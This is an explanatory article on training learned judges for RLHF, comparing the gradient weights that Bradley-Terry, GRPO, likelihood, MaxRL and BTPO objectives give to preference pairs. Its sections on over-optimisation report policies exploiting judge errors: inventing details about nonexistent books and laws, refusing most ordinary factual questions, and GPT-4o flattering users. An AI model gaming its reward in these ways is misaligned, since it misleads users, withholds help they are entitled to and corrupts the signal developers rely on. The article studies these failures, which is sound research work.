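# Reward over-optimisation and under-trained preference pairs in learned judges

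## What is a learned judge, and what does it mean to over-optimise against one?

A learned judge is a language model trained on records of which answers people preferred, so that it can score another model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers use judges because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as helpfulness or a readable style, has no automatic check, and because people cannot rate every answer a training run produces. Researchers also call a judge a reward model or preference model. The model that trains on the judge's scores is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

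A learned judge only approximates human preference. When a policy trains against it for long enough, the judge's scores can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation. The judge's errors have several possible sources, including its training objective. Feng, He and colleagues (2025) argued in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that the objectives commonly used to train reasoning judges neglect the examples that the judge fits worst.

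### The two training stages

A judge is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the usual two-stage method to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

In the first stage developers fit the judge with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each response has a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that one response beats the other. For responses A and B with scores a and b,

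P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Suppose the judge gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The probability that A wins is then about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the gap counts. Let q be the probability the judge assigns to the person's actual choice. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is −log q. If the person preferred A, q is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; if the person preferred B, q is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and so maximises the average of log q. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that maximising the average of q itself is a different objective. Feng and colleagues' objection depends on that difference.

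In the second stage the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the judge scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, the algorithm would chase the score wherever it led, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average judge score − τ × KL(policy, starting model),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved. In the simplest version the judge stays fixed throughout this stage, so any mistake it has learned stays available to the policy.

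### Scalar, pairwise and pointwise judges

The oldest and simplest design is the scalar judge. Developers take a language model, replace its text output with a small layer that produces one number, and train it with the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass over the data, because further passes risk overfitting.

A generative judge keeps its ability to generate text. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training such judges, describes them as writing free-form judgments before they state a preference. The text before the verdict is called the judge's thought. Some generative judges give a verdict without one.

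A pairwise generative judge reads the prompt and both responses, writes out its reasoning, and picks the better response. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges of this kind with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Pairwise judges are known to have position bias, meaning that the verdict can change when the two responses swap places. To counter this, the team put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and tested a stricter reward that gives 1 only if the judge is right in both orders.

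A pointwise generative judge reads one response at a time, writes a thought about it, and gives it a score. It cannot have position bias because it never sees two responses together. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one to give scores from 0 to 10, although their data contained only labelled pairs. The judge scored the two responses in each pair separately and received a reward of 1 if the order of the scores agreed with the label. Feng and colleagues use a variant that doesn't write a score. After the judge writes its thought, they ask it whether the response is good and use the probability that its next word would be "Yes".

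These judges are not always trained on human preference labels. J1 was trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 built from real chatbot users' prompts and 5,000 from mathematics problems. For the chat prompts, the rejected response answered a deliberately distorted version of the request, so the way the pair was built determined the label without a human annotator.

A scalar judge always gives the same response the same score, but a generative judge samples its thought at random, and two thoughts about the same pair can lead to opposite verdicts. For a pairwise generative judge, q is therefore the probability that a newly sampled thought leads to the verdict that matches the label.

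Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The "policy" can be any model being trained, including a judge. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one prompt, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a judge writes eight thoughts about one preference pair and reaches the right verdict in six, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct output then gets a standardised reward of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. GRPO makes every token of an output more or less likely in proportion to that number, with a limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO),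 needed a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which takes much less computation.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Feng and colleagues complain that judges overfit, and overfitting is easy to confuse with over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, separates them by what each compares. Overfitting compares performance on the same task across two sets of data. An overfitted judge agrees with the labels on its training pairs but does worse on new pairs. This can be detected without a policy by measuring static accuracy, which is the judge's agreement with labels on a fixed test set. In over-optimisation, the comparison is between two measures of the same policy. The policy gets better at earning the judge's score, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. Lambert's examples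 are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare words that the policy repeats because an accident of the judge's training made them score well.

Overfitting in the judge can still lead to over-optimisation against it. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture by Lambert that draws on a 2023 talk by John Schulman, lists three sources of the errors that a policy exploits: a judge that overfits, a judge too weak to represent the preferences, and a policy that trains too hard against the judge.

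Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment that nearly isolates the role of overfitting. The researchers split one preference dataset in half and trained a judge on each half. They then trained a policy against one judge and scored it with both. At first the two scores rose together, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the training judge's score no longer carried over to the other judge's. Both judges had 52 billion parameters and were trained on the same kind of label, so most of the gap must come from what each judge learned from its own half of the data. The experiment can't detect the policy exploiting a mistake that both judges share, such as favouring longer responses, because the two scores will still agree.

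### The proxy-and-gold experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive because they have to rate the policy's answers at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) used a large judge instead. This gold judge, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses, and smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The policy was trained only against a proxy judge, and the gold judge scored the result. Most later work, including work on generative judges, uses some version of this design.

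Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy judge, the number of comparisons it learned from, the size of the policy, the strength of the KL penalty and the method of optimisation. One method was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy judge scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

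- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance at which quality starts to decline. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000.

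Larger proxy judges helped predictably. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted judges of every size, while β shrank as the judge grew. Large and small judges therefore gave similar gains early on, but the gains from large judges peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. More data also helped once the judge had more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, it did little better than chance.

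Two smaller results bear on the argument about neglected pairs. Training the judge for four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. More training on a fixed set of pairs was no substitute for new ones, at least under the Bradley-Terry loss. Gao and colleagues also guessed that two judges with equal loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it were generally true, any change that improved a judge's fit to new pairs would also protect the policy.

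The design has limits that its inventors acknowledged. The gold judge is a model, so the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold judge's labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. The experiment also used only scalar judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) later extended the design to generative judges and found that larger judges still help.

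*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gave a formula for the effect of the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine. With a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the attainable gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Adding data therefore increases the attainable gain slowly. As long as log M is the smaller term, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles it and raises the attainable gain by a factor of about 1.4.

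The fall in the gold score after its peak is less universal than the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines over-optimisation by quality that stops improving and eventually gets worse. But when Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a standard KL penalty, the gold score levelled off and did not fall. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold judges' scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the penalty, which stops the policy from drifting further. This fits Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that the penalty works much like stopping training early. A definition that required a fall would miss all of these runs, so it is better to count a stall as over-optimisation too.

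Their experiment also shows that judges with the same static accuracy can make different errors. Two proxy judges, one built on the open model Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, were trained on the same pool of data and both had an accuracy of 79.8% on held-out pairs. Policies trained against the Qwen judge invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns on at least 97% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama judge did so on 30% or fewer, but they stopped answering most ordinary factual questions (67% in one setting and 98% in another).

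### The GPT-4o episode

Over-optimisation has also affected a product in public use. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes made at once, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

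Before release, the update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The episode is also a poor example for the argument about neglected pairs. If users did reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a judge that fitted their ratings perfectly would have rewarded it too, and a better training objective could not have prevented that.

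### The claim in two steps

Feng and colleagues focus on how well the judge fits the labels. A preference pair is under-trained while q is still low on it, and well-trained once q is close to 1. They write that earlier reinforcement-learning methods give every pair the same weight, so the judge overfits the well-trained pairs and ignores the under-trained ones.

Linking this to over-optimisation requires two claims. The first is that the objective neglects under-trained pairs, so the judge keeps making mistakes that training could have corrected. The second is that this neglect harms the policy, because a policy in training finds and exploits those mistakes. The first claim can be true without the second, because a judge may be wrong about many training pairs that look nothing like the answers a policy later writes.

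## Which preference pairs does each training objective push on?

Whether an objective neglects under-trained pairs depends partly on its gradient. For one preference pair, let q be the probability that the judge gives the right verdict. The gradient ∇q points in the direction of parameter change that raises q fastest, and its length measures how fast q rises in that direction. In each small training step, expected accuracy, likelihood and GRPO all move the parameters by a sum over pairs, where each pair's term is ∇q times a number that depends only on q.

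### The gradients of the three objectives

The expected-accuracy objective is the average of q, so each pair contributes ∇q itself. A reasoning judge's verdict depends on sampled text, which a training algorithm can't differentiate directly. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this with the identity

∇q = average over sampled outputs of [reward × ∇ log π(output)],

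where the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and π(output) is the probability that the judge writes that output. Subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the judge's own outputs.

The likelihood objective is the average of log q, and the chain rule gives ∇ log q = ∇q / q. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this gradient equals the average of ∇ log π over only the correct outputs. A developer could therefore follow the likelihood gradient by sampling verdicts from the judge until some are correct, then training only on those.

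GRPO's factor comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. A reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(q(1 − q)), so in a large group each pair contributes ∇q / √(q(1 − q)). Davis and Recht identify this as the gradient of 2 arcsin √q. Only the division makes GRPO's objective differ from expected accuracy. Without it, according to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), the average update from a group of G outputs is ∇q × (G − 1)/G, and the constant can be absorbed into the learning rate. These formulas describe a step on freshly sampled outputs and leave out GRPO's limit on step size and its penalty for drift.

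For every kind of judge, the likelihood gradient on a pair is the expected-accuracy gradient multiplied by 1/q. This factor is 50 at q = 0.02 and 1.02 at q = 0.98.

### A judge with one logit

The factor on ∇q doesn't give the whole push, because ∇q itself shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. The simplest case is a judge with a single adjustable number z for each pair, its logit, where q = σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In a scalar judge, z is the gap between the two scores. The derivative of σ(z) is q(1 − q), so ∇q = q(1 − q)∇z. Putting this into the three gradients gives each objective's pair weight on ∇z:

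- expected accuracy: q(1 − q)
- GRPO: q(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √(q(1 − q))
- likelihood: q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q

| q | Expected accuracy | GRPO | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Expected accuracy and GRPO push equally hard on a pair that the judge gets wrong 98% of the time and a pair that it gets right 98% of the time, and they push harder on a pair that it gets right half the time. Likelihood pushes 49 times as hard on the first pair, which is under-trained, as on the second.

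### How far "the same weight" is true

Feng and colleagues say that earlier methods weight every pair equally. This is true of expected accuracy if weight means the factor on ∇q, which is always 1. It is not true of GRPO, the algorithm behind J1, whether weight means the factor on ∇q or on ∇z. Davis and Recht point out that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which is z itself. That objective pushes every logit equally, but the judges that Feng and colleagues criticise do not use it.

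The statement is right about the symmetry. Its criticism that earlier methods ignore under-trained pairs applies to both expected accuracy and GRPO. At q = 0.02, likelihood pushes 50 times as hard as expected accuracy and seven times as hard as GRPO. Its criticism that they overfit well-trained pairs applies only to GRPO, which pushes a pair at q = 0.98 seven times as hard as likelihood does. Plain expected accuracy pushes that pair no harder than likelihood (0.0196 against 0.02).

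Comparisons between columns assume a common learning rate. If a developer doubled the learning rate for expected accuracy, that objective would push as hard as likelihood on a pair at 0.5 and about twice as hard on a pair at 0.98. The ratios within each column, 1 to 1 and 49 to 1, don't depend on the learning rate, so they are safer to rely on.

GRPO also improves hard cases more than plain expected accuracy does. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) simulated 6,000 one-logit problems whose starting difficulties came from a real set of mathematics problems. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO, against 0.88 without its division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each simulated problem had its own parameter, so training on one could not affect another. In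 a real judge, all pairs share parameters, so training on one can undo progress on others.

### What changes for a reasoning judge

A reasoning judge has no single logit, because q sums over every thought that it might write. If we define z as log(q/(1 − q)), then ∇q = q(1 − q)∇z still holds exactly, but ∇z is now the average of ∇ log π over right outputs minus its average over wrong ones. The length of ∇z varies from pair to pair, for instance with how differently the judge represents the two responses, and it may also change with q. The table therefore gives a multiplier, and the full push also depends on the length of ∇z for that pair.

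Bay and Yearick prove a version of this for the finite groups that training uses. If a fraction f of a group's outputs are right, the GRPO update is exactly √(f(1 − f)) times the contrast between that group's right and wrong outputs, for a model of any size. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the factor is f(1 − f). The two factors are 0.33 and 0.11 when either one or seven of eight verdicts are right. The symmetry therefore holds beyond the one-logit simplification.

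Some evidence also suggests that the multiplier dominates in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) measured the full gradient for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a partly trained image classifier, with 131,072 sampled guesses per photograph to remove noise. Under GRPO, the gradient was largest for photographs with a success probability near 0.5 and very small for those near 0. Under the likelihood objective, it was large near 0 and fell towards 1. Both patterns match the table. The classifier wrote no reasoning, so this test supports the one-logit picture only in a setting where it was already most plausible. The paper also measured gradients for a small language model on mathematics problems. The likelihood-based method again gave the largest gradients to problems with success rates near zero, while GRPO did not.

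### Groups without a correct verdict

A reasoning judge cannot compute q exactly, so it learns from a few sampled verdicts. If it samples eight on a pair with q = 0.02, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Every reward in such a group is 0 and equal to the group mean, so GRPO learns nothing from the pair. The same happens at q = 0.98, where about 85% of groups contain only right verdicts. Bay and Yearick call these silent groups and give their frequency as qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ for groups of size G.

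They estimated how common silent groups would be on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of the open model Llama 3.1 8B over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% would give none. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and more sampling does not help on those problems unless the model changes.

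GRPO gets no gradient from a group whose verdicts all agree. This weakens its push at both extremes, so the table's figure of 0.14 holds only for very large groups. With eight verdicts, Bay and Yearick's exact formula gives an average push of about 0.05 at both 0.02 and 0.98. On the well-trained pair, GRPO's push is therefore about two and a half times the likelihood weight, rather than seven times. The argument that GRPO overfits well-trained pairs is weaker at realistic group sizes than the large-group formula suggests.

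One remedy is dynamic sampling, part of a GRPO variant called DAPO. Dynamic sampling discards groups whose verdicts all receive the same reward and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. It also doesn't distinguish between a group of eight right verdicts and a group of eight wrong ones.

Scalar judges avoid this problem because they compute q in a single pass, so a pair with q = 0.02 gets its full push of 0.98 every time the judge trains on it. A reasoning judge trained with GRPO gets little signal from the same pair, because the objective gives the pair a small weight and because in most of its groups every sample earns the same reward, which produces no gradient. The "Yes"-probability judges of Feng and colleagues get a graded signal from every thought.

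### Approaching likelihood through repeated tries

Tajwar and colleagues aim to train on likelihood with a fixed number of samples. They compare objectives by the factor by which each multiplies ∇q. GRPO's factor rises again as q approaches 1, whereas the likelihood factor keeps falling. They suspect this rise is one reason models trained with GRPO lose variety on datasets with many easy problems, but did not test this.

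Their method starts from a series for the logarithm:

log q = −[(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − q)³/3 + …].

The quantity (1 − q)ᵏ is the probability that k independent tries all fail. Writing pass@k for the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, the gradient becomes

∇ log q = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The k-th term in the series for the log-likelihood gradient is (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹∇q. The first term, ∇q, is the expected-accuracy gradient, so expected accuracy is a one-term approximation to likelihood. On a well-trained pair with q = 0.98, the later terms are negligible because the second is only 0.02 times the first. The terms shrink much more slowly on an under-trained pair. At q = 0.02, the first eight sum to 7.5∇q, the first 128 to 46∇q, and the whole series to 50∇q.

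Stopping the series after T terms gives a factor of (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ)/q, which a small change to GRPO can reproduce. The resulting algorithm, MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward as GRPO does, but then divides by that mean instead of the standard deviation. With N outputs per prompt, the version the team runs matches the series up to T = N − 1 on average. Extra samples therefore bring the objective closer to likelihood, whereas under REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

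In a group with a fraction f of right outputs, MaxRL's factor on the contrast is 1 − f. One right verdict in eight gives 0.875 and seven right give 0.125. A group with no right verdict still gives nothing, so with few samples the method falls well short of full likelihood. For a one-logit judge that samples eight verdicts, the average pushes are:

| q | Share of groups that are silent | Expected accuracy | GRPO | MaxRL |
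|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 85% | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

MaxRL now pushes about 6.5 times as hard on the pair at 0.02 as on the pair at 0.98, far below the ratio of 49 to 1, and its push peaks at about q = 0.26. The worst-fitted pairs remain partly neglected unless the developer draws many more samples. With 128 verdicts, the ratio rises back to about 45 to 1.

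### Results on mazes, mathematics and images

Tajwar and colleagues used image classification to compare MaxRL with exact likelihood training. Their network started with a success rate of about 0.1% on ImageNet and received a reward of 1 for each correct sampled guess. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with very many guesses per image. MaxRL came close to exact likelihood training when it had at least 1,024 guesses per image, and GRPO performed better than REINFORCE but worse than MaxRL.

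The largest gains came on mazes. The team trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on a million mazes, sampling 128 paths for each. With one try per held-out maze, the model trained with GRPO solved 39.6% and the model trained with MaxRL solved 84.4%. With 256 tries, they solved 43.0% and 94.3%, so extra tries helped the GRPO model little.

Another experiment comes closer to the complaint about judges, because it reuses a fixed dataset many times. The team trained a language model with 360 million parameters for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO, a mean-centred method that follows the expected-accuracy gradient, peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook them at about 30 passes and kept rising. It finished with 33.2% of test problems right in one try, against 29.3% for GRPO and 27.5% for RLOO. With 1,024 tries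 it reached 83.4%, while the other two stayed below 49%. GRPO and RLOO also left the model solving most training problems either every time or never, while MaxRL left many that it solved only some of the time. Feng and colleagues allege this pattern in judges, but this experiment found it in a model that solves problems.

The gains were smaller on larger models. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 outputs per problem. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered by majority vote over thousands of samples, MaxRL beat GRPO by 74.0% to 72.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark and by 14.0% to 7.0% on the harder BeyondAIME. It also led by 26.7% to 23.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of one problem out of 30. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, MaxRL's models needed up to about 20 times fewer samples than GRPO's to find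 one.

Much of this advantage does not carry over to a judge. Success within 1,024 tries is useful when a checker can recognise the right answer. A judge that picks between two responses will almost always pick the better one at least once in 1,024 verdicts, but the user can't tell which verdicts are correct. The relevant figures for a judge are those for one try and for majority vote, which range from under two points to 45.

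### Stronger, weaker and graded versions

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) describes a family of training objectives whose gradient is ∇q multiplied by q^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives expected accuracy, γ = 1 gives likelihood, and larger values favour under-trained pairs even more strongly. For a one-logit judge, the push at q = 0.02 is 49^γ times the push at q = 0.98, a ratio of 7 to 1 at γ = 0.5 and about 2,400 to 1 at γ = 2.

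Zheng argues, using proofs and a stylised example, that there is no general reason to prefer γ = 1. Extra weight on a pair helps only if it improves the model's performance on that pair and the improvement raises the final score. Extra weight also adds noise. At γ = 1, the step along the average of a group's right outputs is equally large whether the group has one right output or sixteen, but an average based on one has sixteen times the variance. This concern seems more serious for judges than for mathematics, because a two-way verdict can easily be right by luck, and the only right output in a group may contain poor reasoning.

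Tajwar and colleagues had already tested one intermediate member of the family, with γ = 0.5. It beat GRPO on ImageNet but did worse than MaxRL on ImageNet, the mazes and GSM8K, trailing by about 20 points on GSM8K at 2,048 tries. MaxRL matched or beat it on the 4-billion-parameter model. These runs all used the same training settings, including the learning rate. Zheng's analysis implies that this makes the comparison unfair, because a larger γ also produces larger steps, so part of MaxRL's lead could come from step size.

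MaxRL requires rewards of 0 or 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded rewards by treating every reward level as a separate pass mark. The objective averages the log-probability of exceeding each mark, so levels that the model rarely reaches get more weight. In a test where a language model rewrote slow programs, GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which earned a safe reward of 1. On average, the best of 1,024 rewrites from the new method ran 7.7 times as fast as the original program. Such an objective could matter for judges where annotators record how strongly they prefer a response.

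In Ramasubramanian and colleagues' maze experiment, the weighting mattered most for the weakest starting models. They started training from models that found a shortest path between about 0.01% and 1% of the time. The tail-likelihood method learned reliably from the weakest of these, while the expected-reward methods did not. The methods performed similarly when training started from the strongest models. On a task of clicking the right part of a screen, the tail-likelihood method performed about as well as RLOO on the first try and did better only with repeated tries.

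### Whether the weights matter in the end

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain expected accuracy. All of them increase with q, so a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly reaches the same optimum under each one, q = 1 on every question. For such a model, the weights affect only the path training takes. Davis and Recht compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies by task. The later maze and GSM8K results show that the path can matter a great deal when training stops after a limited number of steps.

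Their argument also assumes that every question has a fixed set of right answers, which is often false for preference data. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, and the judge picks A with probability a. Under expected accuracy or GRPO, a label for A and a label for B have equal weight whatever the value of a, so the 70 labels always outweigh the 30 and a moves towards 1. Under likelihood, each label for A has weight 1 − a and each label for B has weight a, so the two sides balance when 70(1 − a) = 30a, at a = 0.7. Even with unlimited training, a likelihood-trained judge therefore reproduces the split among annotators, while judges trained with the other two objectives learn only the majority preference.

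A low q also means something different for a judge than for a model solving a maze or a hard mathematics problem. In those tasks, q is near 0 because right answers are rare among a huge number of possible ones, and every success is worth learning from. A judge that knows nothing about the two responses it compares is right half the time, and at q = 0.5 GRPO and likelihood push equally hard. A judge's q falls to 0.02 only if the judge strongly prefers the response that the label marks as worse, either because it has learned a mistaken rule or because the label is wrong.

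## How does Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization restore the missing weight?

A scalar judge trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gets the weight 1 − q on every pair, but it writes no reasoning. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) set out to give a reasoning judge the same weight. They posted the paper on 17 October 2025 and revised it in March 2026, renaming the method from Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning (DWRL) to Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO). The judge and the central derivation are the same in both versions, but the update to the judge's thoughts differs.

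### A thought, then the probability of "Yes"

The judge reads one response at a time and works in two turns. In the first, it follows a prompt to carefully evaluate some quality of the response, such as helpfulness or correctness, and writes a thought of up to 1,000 tokens. In the second, it rates the response by answering only "Yes" or "No" to a question, such as whether the response is helpful and harmless.

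The training code adds the question to the end of the thought, runs the whole text through the model once, and uses the probability that the next word would be "Yes" as the response's score. The judge never writes the answer. Feng and colleagues credit the idea of scoring by the probability of a fixed answer to earlier work on generative judges. Their own change is to put the question in a separate turn, so that the judge can't be penalised for omitting "Yes" or formatting a number incorrectly.

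Feng and colleagues print a trained 3-billion-parameter judge's thoughts about two answers to a question on making cappuccino. The preferred answer gives rough instructions, and the judge rates it somewhat helpful and lists what is missing. The rejected answer only refers the user to a website, and the judge rates it not helpful at all. The judge ranks the answers correctly, but its reasoning is uneven. It gives the preferred answer 8 out of 10 for harmlessness and then lists faults that have nothing to do with harm, such as the missing ratio of coffee to milk. Training cannot directly correct this, because it depends on the probability of "Yes" after a thought and not on whether the thought makes sense.

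### A ratio of averages

Different thoughts about the same response lead to different "Yes" probabilities. Let s be the "Yes" probability after one particular thought, and let p be the average of s over all the thoughts that the judge might write. With p₊ for the preferred response and p₋ for the rejected one, the judge's probability of siding with the label is

q = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log p as the score. Computing p exactly would require summing over every text the judge could write, so training has to estimate it from a few samples. The labels don't help, because they record which response a person preferred but not which thoughts about it were good.

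Training with unseen variables of this kind usually relies on Jensen's inequality, which implies that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. When the objective is the log of a single average, a developer can instead maximize the average of the logs, which is a lower bound on the objective and is easy to estimate by sampling.

The replacement does not give a valid lower bound for a ratio. Here log q = log p₊ − log(p₊ + p₋), and both terms contain averages over thoughts. Applying Jensen's inequality to either logarithm underestimates it, but the second is subtracted, so its error pushes the result up. The combination can therefore lie above or below log q, and training could raise it while q fell. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) keeps a valid lower bound with a different design that maximises the average log-likelihood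 of the label over sampled reasoning.

### Two weights in one gradient

Feng and colleagues give up on a bound and estimate the gradient of log q itself. Differentiating the two terms gives

∇ log q = ∇p₊/p₊ − (∇p₊ + ∇p₋)/(p₊ + p₋),

and collecting the terms in ∇p₊ and ∇p₋ turns this into

∇ log q = [p₋/(p₊ + p₋)] × (∇ log p₊ − ∇ log p₋).

The fraction in square brackets is 1 − q. Feng and colleagues call it the misalignment weight because it is large when the judge disagrees with the label. It multiplies the gradient of the judge's log-odds, log p₊ − log p₋, so each pair gets exactly the same weight as in the likelihood objective.

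The remaining task is to estimate ∇ log p for each response. A change in the judge's parameters can alter p in two ways: it can change the "Yes" probability after a given thought, or it can change how often the judge writes that thought. The product rule and the REINFORCE identity together give

∇p = average over thoughts of s × [∇ log s + ∇ log π(thought)],

where π(thought) is the probability that the judge writes the thought. Since ∇ log p = ∇p/p, Feng and colleagues divide by p, which they estimate from the same n sampled thoughts:

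∇ log p ≈ sum over the n thoughts of w × [∇ log s + ∇ log π(thought)],

w = s / (sum of s over the n thoughts).

The weights w are called self-normalised because they add up to 1 within each group of thoughts. A thought that leads to a "Yes" probability of 0.4 gets twice the weight of one that leads to 0.2. If s could only be 0 or 1, the formula would average over the successful thoughts and ignore the rest, as in Davis and Recht's account of the likelihood gradient.

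The ∇ log s part trains the rating that follows a thought, and the ∇ log π part trains how the model writes thoughts. Both parts have a minus sign for the rejected response, so training lowers its ratings and favours thoughts that lead to a low "Yes" probability.

### Four thoughts about each response

Feng and colleagues sample four thoughts per response. If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for the preferred response and 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 for the rejected one, the averages are 0.25 and 0.60. The judge's preference probability q is then 0.25/0.85, or 0.29, and the misalignment weight is 0.71.

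To decide which thoughts to reinforce, the October version subtracts 1/n from each self-normalised weight. With four thoughts, 1/n is 0.25, the average weight in the group, so a thought has to do better than average to gain. Because 1/n is a constant, subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient. The table shows the results multiplied by 0.71, with the sign reversed for the rejected response. It omits a further division by the number of thoughts and by the length of each one.

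| Response | "Yes" probability | Self-normalised weight | Push on the rating | Push on the thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.2 | 0.20 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Preferred | 0.4 | 0.40 | +0.28 | +0.11 |
| Preferred | 0.1 | 0.10 | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Preferred | 0.3 | 0.30 | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Rejected | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Rejected | 0.7 | 0.29 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| Rejected | 0.5 | 0.21 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
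| Rejected | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0 |

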